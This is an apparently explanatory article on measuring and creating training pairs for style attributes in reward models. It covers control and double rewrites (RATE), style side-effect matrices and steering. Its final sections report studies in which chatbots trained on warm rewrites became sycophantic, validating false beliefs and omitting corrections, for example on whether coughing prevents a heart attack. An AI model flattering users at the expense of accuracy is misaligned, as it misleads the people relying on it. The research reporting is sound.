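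Pairs made by deletion also show empathy only as something added, so they can't show what an unempathetic writer gets wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' example, someone with bipolar disorder asks for help, and the original response begins "Don't worry!" The more empathetic version removes that sentence and adds three others.

Any method that removes the attribute needs originals that already have it, which the developer may lack. Removal also reverses the tidying problem. If people wrote the funny originals and a language model wrote the plain versions, the typos are in the funny originals, and a component trained on these pairs could learn to reward typos.

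### A control rewrite

To get rid of the tidying problem, the developer can put both sides through the language model. One copy of the reply gets the instruction "make this funnier and change nothing else". The other gets a matched-control instruction, such as "rephrase this and keep it exactly as serious as it is". The comparison is then between the two rewrites, and the original drops out:

$$R(x, \text{funnier rewrite}) - R(x, \text{control rewrite})$$

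Guo and colleagues used controls of this kind when they rephrased Reddit posts without changing the level of anger. PrefPalette's pairs are partly protected in the same way, because the same language model writes all five versions of a comment.

The control should involve about as much editing as the rewrite it is meant to match. A model told to change nothing important may return the text almost word for word, typos included, and such a control accounts for very little of what rewriting does. Developers can check this by counting the changed words in each version. Even a good control accounts only for the changes that any rewriting would cause. It would not account for a deadline that the model dropped to make room for a joke, because the control would still include the deadline.

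Liu and colleagues use the reward model, rather than the pairs, to deal with changes that the different rewrites have in common. As their method learns which internal dimension corresponds to length, confidence and so on, a separate term in the training objective captures these shared changes, so that the model doesn't learn them as part of the named attributes.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, applied the same idea to whole training sets. They had a language model rewrite the chatbot replies in 1,617 conversations to be warmer while communicating the same content, then fine-tuned five chatbots on the result. The chatbots' error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. To test whether fine-tuning itself caused the increase, the researchers also fine-tuned two of the chatbots on the same conversations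 with the replies rewritten to be cold. The cold versions did about as well as the original chatbots or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower.

This makes it unlikely that rewriting or fine-tuning in general caused the errors. But Ibrahim and colleagues describe the cold style as direct, concise and emotionally neutral, so comparing warm with cold replies also includes any effect of directness and brevity. A third set of replies, rephrased without changing their warmth, would have been a closer control.

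### Rewriting the rewrite

RATE (Reber et al., ICML 2025) gets a similar cancellation without a separate control instruction. A language model rewrites a funny reply to be serious, then rewrites that version to be funny again. RATE compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original.

The method is easiest to understand next to the two simpler estimators it improves on. Let $w_i$ be 1 if reply $y_i$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the number of replies of each kind. The naive estimator uses no rewrites and just subtracts one average score from the other:

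$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i, y_i)$$

Now let $s_i$ be the original's score, $s_i'$ the score of its rewrite, which has the opposite value of the attribute, and $s_i''$ the score after a second rewrite has restored the original value. The single-rewrite estimator compares each reply with its own rewrite, always subtracting the version without the attribute, and averages these differences:

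$$\tilde{\delta}_i = \begin{cases} s_i - s_i' & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ s_i' - s_i & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

RATE, the double-rewrite estimator, replaces the original with the rewrite of the rewrite:

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} s_i'' - s_i' & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ s_i' - s_i'' & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

Averaging $\delta_i$ over the replies that originally had the attribute estimates the effect on the treated, and averaging over the rest estimates the effect on the untreated. Weighting these two averages by each group's share of the replies estimates the average treatment effect.

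In one of the paper's examples, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites the opening to start with a consonant, "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and also corrects the spelling, which it was not asked to do. The score rises to −5.6. The rewrite of that rewrite begins "It was great" and also scores −5.6. The single-rewrite estimator would give an effect of −2 points for starting with a vowel, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives zero.

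The same thing can happen with errors of meaning. Another reviewer wrote that "My girlfriend" had brought a film round. To make the review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed this to "An ex-girlfriend", and when asked to reverse the change it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". The two rewrites are the texts being compared, and both contain the error, so it can't explain a difference between their scores.

### What has to hold for the errors to cancel

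Reber and colleagues divide a reply's properties into three groups. $W$ is the target attribute, $Z$ is everything that rewriting never changes, such as language or topic, and $\xi$ is everything that rewriting might change by accident, such as typos. Their proof requires two assumptions about $\xi$.

The first assumption is that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The new value of $\xi$ comes from the same probability distribution whether the model adds the attribute or removes it. A rewriter that corrects every typo in both directions satisfies this assumption, and so does one that corrects typos at random with the same probability in both directions.

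The second is that these changes add to the reward without interacting with the attribute or with $Z$. The score for a reply to prompt $x$ is then a sum of two separate parts, $f$ and $g$:

$$\text{score} = f(x, W, Z) + g(x, \xi)$$

RATE requires a typo to lower the reward by the same amount in a funny reply as in a serious one. Suppose instead that a reward model adds 0.5 points for a joke in clean text but only 0.2 in text full of typos, because the typos spoil the joke. If all the originals are full of typos, the effect of humor on their reward is 0.2. RATE would estimate it as 0.5, because both of the texts it compares are clean.

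Under the two assumptions, the proof is short. Write $\xi'$ for the accidental properties after the first rewrite and $\xi''$ for those after the second. For a reply that started with the attribute, the expected difference is

$$f(x, 1, Z) - f(x, 0, Z) + \mathbb{E}[g(x, \xi'')] - \mathbb{E}[g(x, \xi')]$$

The last two terms cancel because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution, leaving the effect of the attribute. The theorem also requires that the reward be bounded and that the replies be a random sample from a population containing both kinds. RATE's three estimates are then unbiased and $\sqrt{n}$-consistent, so their typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

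Reber and colleagues call their theorem's assumptions merely sufficient, and say its purpose is to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in at least some circumstances.

### When the errors depend on direction

Humor is a good candidate for breaking the first assumption, because a rewriter that adds jokes is likely to loosen the tone as well, and one that removes them is likely to stiffen it. Take an invented reward model that gives 0.50 points for humor, subtracts 0.40 for typos and subtracts 0.30 for each unit of informality. A humorous reply goes through the two rewrites as follows:

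| Text | Humor | Typos | Informality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous original | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Serious rewrite | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.03 |
| Rewrite back to humorous | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.26 |

The single-rewrite estimate is the original's score minus the serious rewrite's, or −0.02. It suggests that the reward model is indifferent to humor. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.26 − (−0.03) = 0.29, which is much better but still far below the true 0.50. Splitting each estimate into its parts shows why:

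$$\text{single:}\quad 0.50 - 0.40 - 0.30\,(0.5 - 0.1) = -0.02$$

$$\text{double:}\quad 0.50 - 0 - 0.30\,(0.8 - 0.1) = 0.29$$

The typo error cancels because neither rewrite has typos. But the informality error grows from −0.12 to −0.21, since the language model writes funny replies more casually than the original author did.

Collecting more replies wouldn't help. Starting from serious replies wouldn't help either if the rewriter behaves the same way. It would write a funny version with informality 0.8, then turn that into a serious version with informality 0.1, and the result would again be 0.29.

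A matched control might do better here. If the model rephrases the humorous original at the same level of humor, correcting the typos and leaving informality at 0.5, the result scores 0.35, which is 0.38 above the serious rewrite. The control does better only because it keeps the original author's tone. If the control instruction also made the reply more casual, the advantage would shrink or disappear.

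(A developer who counts casual wording as part of humor would have no complaint about the 0.29. The specification for the flight reply doesn't allow this, because it keeps the wording outside the joke the same.)

### Planted typos and other tests

Reber and colleagues tested the estimators on IMDB film reviews, in a setup where the correct answer was known. The attribute was whether a review started with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, and varied the share of misspelled words. A reward model should give lower scores for typos but not for an opening vowel, so the correct estimate of the vowel's effect is close to zero at every typo rate. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero.

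The result is clear, but typos are the most favorable case possible for the method. GPT-4o corrects them almost every time, whichever way it is rewriting, so the first assumption holds. The experiment shows that double rewriting removes this kind of error, but it gives no evidence about errors like the informality in the table above.

In another experiment, Reber and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model. The classifier, a small language model named DistilBERT, scores how positive a text is, and length should have little influence on that score. They selected reviews so that length and sentiment became increasingly correlated. At first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, and by the end all of the positive reviews and none of the negative ones were. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly. Both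 rewrite estimates stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not.

They also tested helpfulness, an attribute that should affect the reward. Using HelpSteer, a dataset of replies with human ratings, they estimated the effect of helpfulness on the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, while selecting replies so that it correlated more and more strongly with complexity. The naive estimate rose with the correlation. The two rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, and RATE's varied less. Nobody knows the true effect, so the test shows only that the rewrite estimates barely depend on how the researchers selected the replies.

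### How much reward models like length

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several of the best public reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of the naive method.

The company NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several suspected biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have accidentally started to penalize complexity.

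The paper lists ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and for their rewrites. When each original is compared with its rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by 0.019 on average. When each rewrite is compared with a rewrite of itself, the longer version scores higher only five times out of eight, and its average lead falls to 0.002.

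The direction of the rewrite also matters. In the single-rewrite comparison, the longer version leads by 0.029 when GPT-4o lengthened a short answer and by 0.009 when it shortened a long one. This would happen if GPT-4o also tidied the answers it rewrote. Some of the short originals are very untidy, and one begins a sentence with "back then in the days of wolfenstein and quake", all in lower case. Eight answers are far too few to settle anything about length bias, but they show how much of an apparent preference can come from the rewriting.

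Length does seem to have some effect of its own. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference for wordier replies, and because they borrowed the double rewrite, both replies in each comparison were machine-written.

### What double rewriting costs and where it breaks down

Double rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o at a bulk discount to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice for roughly $60, or about an eighth of a cent per rewrite. A matched control also takes two rewrites per original, so cost doesn't favor either method.

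The bigger difficulty is the time it takes to find instructions that work. Reber and colleagues describe a cycle of generating rewrites, reading them and adjusting the prompt. For instance, when a reply was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they had to tell it not to.

Some replies have no clear value of the attribute. One neutral reply, labeled "negative", asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to "always the same size" or "perfectly square". After two rewrites, the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Another reply called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup but was also labeled negative. The first rewrite made it a wonderful example and the second a disappointing one. ArmoRM scored the original 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102 and the second 0.051. RATE would attribute the whole drop to sentiment, though the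 original reply wasn't negative. Off-target changes don't cause these mistakes, and rewriting twice makes them worse.

### Double rewrites as training pairs

RATE's guarantee applies to an average, so any single pair may still differ in several ways. But if the first assumption holds, accidental changes are no more common on the funny side than on the plain side, which is what training pairs need. The second assumption concerns only the scores of a finished reward model. So a developer training on double rewrites has to worry mainly about attributes that differ repeatedly between the two sides, like the informality in the worked example, which would be 0.8 on one side and 0.1 on the other.

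Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites for measurement but not for training. To make training pairs, they had GPT-4o add an unwanted feature, such as jargon, to a rejected reply, and paired the result with the original chosen reply. Only the rejected replies were rewritten, so any traces of rewriting were always in the replies that the reward model learned to score lower.

Training on double rewrites has its own drawback. Every training text has been through the rewriter, so the data will lack the typos and odd phrasing that the component will encounter if it later scores messages written by people. The loss is probably small if the component will only score a chatbot's replies, which seldom have typos.

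## What else changes in tone and style

Cho and colleagues measured an effect in real models similar to that of the invented rewriter whose jokes always came with looser wording. When they asked models for one style, more than half of the other styles they checked also shifted noticeably. The models wrote new answers rather than rewrites, and humor was not among the styles tested, so the results don't apply directly to a humor component.

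### Thirteen styles and eight models

Cho and colleagues looked for styles that developers ask for by searching the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, for papers on chatbots from January 2023 to June 2025. They collected style words from the prompts in 125 papers, kept those that occurred in at least five, and dropped the three that concern length. This left 13 words: efficient, impartial, expert, helpful, outgoing, friendly, curious, polite, engaging, empathetic, professional, informative and caring. Humor is not on the list, presumably because fewer than five papers asked for it.

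They then gave two kinds of messages to eight models, ranging from the open Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The task messages were real requests to chatbots, such as how to get rid of mosquitos. The daily messages opened everyday conversations, such as by asking if a seat is taken. Each kind had ten messages on each of ten topics. For every message, a model wrote one neutral reply and five replies in each style, all with the same target length.

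The judge model compared each styled reply with the neutral one on all 13 styles. For example, it compared a friendly reply with the neutral one on professionalism, curiosity and efficiency as well as friendliness.

### How to read the effect matrix

The results for one model and one kind of message fill a 13-by-13 matrix. Each row is a style the researchers requested, and each column is a style the judge looked for. Each cell gives a win rate, the percentage of 500 comparisons in which the judge picked the styled reply over the neutral one. A win rate of 50% means the request had no visible effect on that column's style. The 13 diagonal cells show whether each request worked, and the other 156 show what else changed.

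Writing $W(a,b)$ for the win rate on style $b$ when the request was for style $a$, the shift in a cell is

$$D(a,b) = 100 \times |W(a,b) - 0.5|$$

Eight models and two kinds of message give 16 matrices. The off-diagonal cells shifted by an average of 16.6 percentage points, so a typical unrequested style had a win rate of about 33% or 67%. The average for a single matrix ranged from 7.8 to 22.3 points.

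Across the matrices, 55.8% of the off-diagonal cells shifted by at least 10 points and passed a significance test corrected for the 156 comparisons. The test averaged the five replies to each message because replies to the same message are not independent.

A win rate measures how consistently a style changes, not how much. If every friendly reply were slightly less professional than the neutral one, the cell could fall to 0%. If one friendly reply in five were far less professional and the rest were no different from neutral, it would be about 40%. For training pairs, the consistent small change is probably worse, because it doesn't average out.

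Style names poorly predict which styles will change together. Cho and colleagues measured how similar the names are in meaning by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the words, and this similarity explained only 12.9% of the variance in win rates. Still, asking for one practical style, such as expert or informative, tends to raise the other practical styles, and the same is true of social styles. When GPT-5-mini was asked to be empathetic in everyday conversation, its replies won 84% of comparisons on empathy and 67% on being outgoing. An empathy component trained on such pairs would have few examples of replies that are empathetic but reserved.

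### Friendly but less professional

The effects between practical and social styles can be negative. When Llama 3.1 8B had to be friendly in everyday conversation, the judge preferred its reply to the neutral one on professionalism in only 37.6% of the 500 comparisons.

To rank such cases by how surprising they are, Cho and colleagues defined a side effect score. It uses the win rate's distance from 50%, called $N$ here, and the similarity of the two names compared with the average pair of names, called $Z$. Each is divided by its typical spread, to put them on a common scale. The score is

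$$\text{SES} = |N - Z| \cdot \min(|N|, |Z|)$$

if $N$ and $Z$ have opposite signs and the win rate differs significantly from 50%. Otherwise it is zero. For Llama's friendly replies, $Z$ is 1.467, because "friendly" and "professional" are more alike in meaning than most pairs on the list, and $N$ is −0.789. The score is therefore 2.256 × 0.789, or 1.78.

The score excludes shifts that the attribute names would lead one to expect, such as friendly replies also being caring. That suits a study of unexpected shifts, but a developer making pairs has to worry about the expected ones too, because they confound a pair just as badly.

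The top-ranked side effect in everyday conversation for six of the eight models was that friendly replies became less professional. On a separate set of messages, those six models' friendly replies won between 9% and 36% of comparisons on professionalism.

Cho and colleagues looked for the cause in the replies of one of the six, Gemma 4 E4B. In 62% of the pairs, only the friendly reply had an exclamation mark. The share was 66.9% among pairs where the judge found the friendly reply less professional and 29.2% among the others. The friendly replies also added good wishes, expressions of concern and follow-up questions. A rewriter could easily remove the exclamation marks, but the good wishes are much of what makes the replies friendly, and it probably could not keep them and still sound as reserved as before.

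### Effects that differ by direction

In an earlier version of the study, with three models and no control for length, some pairs of styles affected each other in opposite directions. Asking for empathetic replies raised the win rate on impartiality to 57.6%, but asking for impartial replies lowered the win rate on empathy to 40.1%. Asking for expert replies raised efficiency to 66.0%, while asking for efficient replies lowered expertise to 34.6%, perhaps because the model left out depth to save words.

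A developer therefore can't use one number to describe how entangled empathy and impartiality are. The empathy row of the matrix shows what else changes in pairs written for empathy, while the empathy column shows which other components' pairs will differ in empathy by accident.

The direction of these changes may not be stable. In the later version, which controlled length, Gemma 4 E4B's expert replies won only 34% of comparisons on efficiency, the reverse of the earlier result. Cho and colleagues found that these replies added caveats, alternatives and risk scenarios, which made the immediate answer harder to find. The two versions differ in their models, judge and length control, and it isn't clear which difference reversed the effect.

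(Any shift that regularly follows the requested style also violates RATE's assumption that accidental changes are the same in both directions of rewriting.)

### Four remedies

Cho and colleagues tried to undo the top-ranked side effect for each model and kind of message in four ways:

- Prompting added the damaged style to the request, as in "Please be friendly but professional". If the side effect was an unwanted increase, the request was for one style "but not" the other.
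- Steering left the prompt alone and added a vector to the model's internal activations as it wrote. The vector was the average difference between the activations for a prompt that required the damaged style and one that required the default.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate the replies from the prompting remedy.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer those replies to the merely friendly ones.

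The averages below cover the five open models whose main problem in everyday conversation was that friendliness reduced professionalism. All percentages are win rates against neutral replies.

| Remedy | Friendly | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 17% |
| Prompting | 70% | 60% |
| Steering | 66% | 41% |
| SFT | 64% | 55% |
| DPO | 59% | 45% |

Every remedy recovered some professionalism and lost a good deal of friendliness. The same happened across the 12 combinations of model and message type where Cho and colleagues tried all four remedies. The requested style's average win rate fell from 78% to 61% with prompting, 56% with steering or SFT, and 51% with DPO, which is hardly distinguishable from not asking for the style at all.

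In one exception, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became both more professional (36% to 81%) and friendlier (70% to 83%) with the prompting remedy, so the two styles are compatible in principle.

These results look better for writing training pairs than for running a chatbot. Losing a third of its friendliness makes a chatbot a worse product, but a training pair needs only a noticeable difference in the target attribute. It matters more that the off-target win rate is close to 50%. Prompting overshot that mark, making replies more professional than the neutral ones, and SFT came closer. GPT-5-mini came closest when Cho and colleagues asked it to be empathetic but not outgoing, with win rates of 76% on empathy and 52% on being outgoing.

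Those figures cover only the two styles the remedies targeted. In the earlier version of the study, the remedies also changed other styles, including politeness and engagement.

The DPO results are a small example of training on confounded pairs. For Qwen3.5 9B in everyday conversation, the chosen replies were more professional than the rejected ones but less friendly, winning 77% of comparisons on friendliness while the rejected replies won 94%. The model apparently learned both differences and exaggerated them. After training, its replies won 89% of comparisons on professionalism, compared with 58% for the chosen replies, and only 43% on friendliness.

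### How far to trust the judge

People who like someone tend to rate all of that person's qualities highly, and a judge model might do the same with replies. If so, part of the matrix would reflect the judge's habits, and the texts would differ less than the matrix suggests. The instructions allowed no ties, which makes this more likely. If the judge detects no difference in professionalism, it still has to pick a reply and may choose based on some other quality.

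To check the judge, Cho and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repeat the comparisons for five of the eight models. The two judges agreed on 76% of about 844,000 comparisons, where guessing would give about half. Their win rates, which average over many comparisons, agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.979 and a typical difference of 3.4 points. So a single verdict is unreliable, but a cell of the matrix doesn't depend much on which of the two models judged it. The two models could still share a bias, and Cho and colleagues say the check doesn't replace human validation.

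A general liking for a reply can't explain why friendly replies are judged less professional, and the exclamation marks are real differences in the text. General liking more plausibly explains some of the positive effects within a group, such as empathetic replies also seeming outgoing. To check those effects, a developer would have to ask people.

Cho and colleagues picked the most extreme pair in each matrix, which probably also overstates the largest effects somewhat, since extreme results usually shrink when measured again. Gemma 4 E4B's friendly replies won 13% of comparisons on professionalism with the original messages and 23% with new ones. For GPT-5-mini, the top-ranked effect in the task messages was that professional replies seemed more empathetic. With new messages, those replies won 46% of comparisons on empathy, so the effect disappeared. The 16.6-point average doesn't have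 this problem, because it covers every pair.

None of the eight models was among the strongest of late 2026. Stronger models may separate styles better, but the larger models here did not do better than the smaller ones. Friendly replies won 9% of comparisons on professionalism for Qwen3.5 27B and 15% for Qwen3.5 9B, and the larger Gemma model also did worse than the smaller one.

### Steering one trait and moving others

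A developer could also make pairs by steering the model, turning a trait up for one reply and down for the other. Most research on this uses the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the intended personality trait most, but also changed others. A standard theory in psychology predicts which traits should rise and fall together, and the results matched it in 46% of cases. Human personality is therefore an unreliable guide to which other traits steering will change.

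The evidence is mixed on whether the cause lies inside the model. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) found that the directions for the five traits share a small common space. This suggests overlap, although five directions can't span more than five dimensions anyway. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that the traits' directions were nearly perpendicular. Even perpendicular directions would not guarantee separate effects in the text, because a single exclamation mark can make a reply both friendlier and less professional.

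Steering had a negligible effect on fluency in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. Bhandari and colleagues also report fluent text, but they chose the steering strength to keep average fluency above 3.5 on a five-point scale.

Fluent text can still be worse in other ways. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), increasing agreeableness helped with managing anger but slightly hurt tasks that call for self-assertion, and increasing openness helped creativity but reduced responsibility. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that openness and extraversion affected task performance most, by about 12% each, and neuroticism least, by 4%.

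In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) directly steered models toward or away from humor and six other traits as the models answered school test questions. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Steering Qwen3 4B toward humor lowered its grades by 0.42, the largest drop of any trait for that model. Steering it toward seriousness also lowered its grades, as did steering it toward the opposite of each other trait. If steering in either direction does damage, pairing two replies steered in opposite directions would cancel the damage only to the extent that it is equal in both. The much larger Qwen3 32B showed no significant effects, although each estimate rests on only 100 answers.

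### Humor and rewrites of fixed text

Fewer studies measure humor directly. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could control humor while also controlling persuasiveness. They asked models for texts at five levels of humor, from none to the maximum, and had GPT-4.1 rank the five texts. They compared this ranking with the requested order using a rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders matched and 0 means they were unrelated.

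In one of the three tasks, the models turned structured data into prose. This task is the closest to rewriting because the content was largely fixed. The table lists the correlations for humor when the models had no instruction about persuasiveness, when they were asked for the same level of it in all five texts, and when the requested level varied at random.

| Model | Humor only | Same persuasiveness | Random persuasiveness |
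|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Llama had almost no control over humor once it was given a second instruction. The other two models did much better, but their control of humor also weakened when the requested persuasiveness varied, so the persuasiveness instruction affected how funny the texts were. Humor instructions also interfered with persuasiveness. In the same task, Qwen's correlation for persuasiveness fell from 0.99 to 0.83 when the requested humor varied.

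The results from Labroo and colleagues are mainly relevant to the instruction to "change nothing else". Each quality that the rewriter must keep constant is another instruction to follow while writing the joke, and a weak model may write a worse joke as a result. The study did not test whether a request for humor alone makes a text less persuasive, which is the question for rewrite pairs.

Humor can also bring in stereotypes. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six open models complete 10,000 jokes, then scored the results for humor, stereotypes and toxicity. Jokes with stereotypes or toxic content scored 10% to 21% higher for humor on average than the rest. Telling the models to imitate famous comedians raised the share of stereotyped jokes from 54.9% to 59.1%, according to a trained classifier.

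The overall levels mean little because Dogra and colleagues deliberately took their openings from jokes with stereotyped punchlines, and their two methods of detecting toxicity disagreed widely. One flagged 71% of the ordinary completions and the other 35%. Every text was also a joke, so there was no plain version to compare. The result matters most for a developer who generates several funny rewrites and keeps the one with the highest humor score, because that selection would favor stereotypes.

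Dogra and colleagues also examined headlines from Horvitz and colleagues' study, in which language models had turned serious headlines into satire. As in a rewrite pair, the models added humor to an existing text. The satire was more stereotyped and usually more toxic, and stereotypes were up to 10% more common in the headlines that people found funny. News satire often makes fun of groups of people, though, and jokes about something like a cancelled flight are less likely to do so.

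Cho and colleagues' results weakly suggest that fixed text limits the side effects of other styles. Gemma 4 E4B's expert replies looked less efficient than neutral ones in 62% to 80% of comparisons on most topics, but in only 56% when the model answered questions about a given passage and 52% when it processed a given text, for example by translating or summarizing it. With 50 comparisons per topic, both of these lower figures could easily differ from 50% by chance. The expert replies to these requests also added far fewer adjectives and less new content, so the instruction may have had little effect of any kind.

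We don't know how much else changes in style when a modern model rewrites a reply for humor or empathy, because nobody seems to have published the experiment that would measure it. In that experiment, one of the strongest current models would rewrite each ordinary chatbot reply twice, once for the target attribute and once as a matched control. People would then compare the two versions on a dozen other styles.

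## What changes in meaning and accuracy

A friendly reply with too many exclamation marks still gives the right information, but some requests to change a reply's style also change what it says. For a few attributes, no rewriter could avoid this.

### When the attribute is a claim

Changes in meaning are clearest when the rewrite targets sentiment. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of film reviews and nothing else. One reviewer had expected the cast's acting instructors to "apologize for how poor the acting was". In the positive version, the instructors have "crafted such unique performances". Another reviewer dismissed anyone who called the acting great, and the positive version dismisses anyone who calls it terrible.

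It is hard to see what else GPT-4o could have done. The reviewer's low opinion of the film consists largely of the claim that the acting was poor, and that claim can't be made favorably. Saying the acting was so bad that it was fun to watch would add a new claim. In "Unfortunately, the film starts at eight", by contrast, changing one word reverses the sentiment without changing the starting time. The reviews lack overlap because the same judgments of the acting almost never occur with both sentiments.

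A third reviewer called a film the worst and gave it "a 2 instead of a 1" out of kindness. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the rating, so the rewritten review contradicts itself by giving the best movie a 2.

If a developer counts judgments of the acting as part of sentiment, these pairs are not confounded. But a component trained on them will reward praise of bad acting, so "favorable judgments" would be a more accurate label than "positive tone".

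Human raters seem to accept the reversal. In *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2025), people rated how well sentiment rewrites preserved the original, with 4 or more counting as a success. Rewrites by people averaged 4.7 and those by the study's model 4.1. If the raters had counted reversed judgments as lost meaning, most of these rewrites would have failed. A competing system scored 4.5 on preservation but about a point lower than the study's model on changing the sentiment, so it may have preserved more meaning simply by changing less.

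### Jokes that replace facts

A joke needs an incongruity, two things that don't fit together, and a plain reply about rebooking has none. The rewriter has to add one or distort something already in the reply. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard that compares jokes by nine models, associates better humor with incongruity, conciseness, escalation and absurdity. A rewriter trying to be concise may cut "until 6 p.m.", while escalation involves exaggerating and absurdity usually means saying something false.

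In satire, the false claim can be the whole joke, as in the headline about a "delicious" new species, where deleting that word removes both. A chatbot's reply leaves more room, because the joke can sit beside the facts:

> You can rebook free until the end of time.

> You can rebook free until the end of time or 6 p.m., whichever comes first.

Both replies contain the same absurd phrase. In the first, it replaces the deadline, so a hurried traveler might conclude that there isn't one. The second reply keeps the deadline and is literally true. "The plane is taking a personal day" is false but harmless, since nobody will believe it.

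Humor can be separated from content when the reply has room for a joke outside the statements that the reader will act on. The answer to "What is 7 times 8?" has very little room for a joke, and a rewriter that must add one may spoil the answer. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) sensibly lets its editing model declare an edit infeasible. When the model does edit, it must change only the target attribute and leave even awkward phrasing alone.

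### Comfort and agreement

Acknowledging a feeling need not change any fact, so empathy looks easier to isolate. The difficulty is that feelings are often about something. Suppose a traveler writes, "They cancelled my flight because I complained last month, and I'm furious", when the real cause was fog. Three empathetic openings are possible:

> Being stranded is infuriating, and I'm sorry.

> You have every right to be furious with them.

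> It's awful to be punished for speaking up.

An instruction to be "more empathetic" allows all three rewrites. The first acknowledges the anger without giving a reason for it. The second is the troublesome one because it mentions only the anger but implies that the airline deserves it. The third affirms the false belief.

One precaution is to give the rewriter the correct answer. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* when they made pairs of empathetic and unempathetic replies to factual questions. GPT-4o wrote both replies in each pair from the same reference answer, so that correctness would not vary with empathy.

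Rewriting can also damage a reply that was already empathetic. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a companion chatbot, describes how its training data for an empathy reward model was made. A language model inferred what a user wanted from a conversation, then wrote five replies and graded them from 1 to 5. A second step rewrote replies to improve them, and the best version became the preferred reply in each training pair.

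The second step often over-revised replies already graded 4 or 5. These replies lost coherence, empathy or style, and some fell to a 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the models tried, but the problem remained. Zhang and colleagues solved it by rewriting only replies graded 3 or lower.

Over-revision is especially harmful if the developer labels pairs according to the rewrite instruction, as PrefPalette does. A rewrite that is less empathetic than the original is then labeled as more empathetic, and the component learns the reverse of what the developer wanted. The cutoff prevents this, but if the developer rewrites only weak replies, few rewrite pairs will compare a good reply with a better one.

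### Training chatbots on warm rewrites

The largest experiment on what happens after training is the study of warm chatbots that gave the earlier example of a control rewrite. Its final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), reports the accuracy results in more detail.

GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies for the training set. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) printed the full prompt, which included instructions to "Preserve all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content without change" and to add little. It also included instructions to reassure and comfort the user, including by "validating their feelings". These instructions can conflict when the original reply tells a user they are wrong.

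The researchers compared only 50 randomly chosen warm rewrites with their originals. Even if all 50 had been faithful, up to about 6% of the full set, or some 200 replies, could still have contained changed facts.

After training, the five chatbots made more errors on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The warm chatbots' error rate was 7.4 points higher than the original chatbots' on plain questions, 11.9 points higher when the user's message expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer.

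The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 web page of the same title gives an example. Asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most chatbots call the idea a hoax. A warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". This reply omits the correction and falsely suggests that coughing can help.

Warm chatbots also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Length explains little of the increase in errors, which averaged 7.4 points before adjusting for length and 7.0 after.

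### Changed facts or a warm manner?

These errors may have arisen because the rewriting put false statements into the training data, or because the chatbots generalized from a warm manner to a habit of not contradicting people. Ibrahim and colleagues favor the second explanation. They argue that people who write warmly often avoid direct contradiction, so a model trained to write warmly may avoid it too.

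The same kind of training did little or no harm in the cold control, which helps to decide between them. The final version of the study added GPT-4o to this control, with a similar result.

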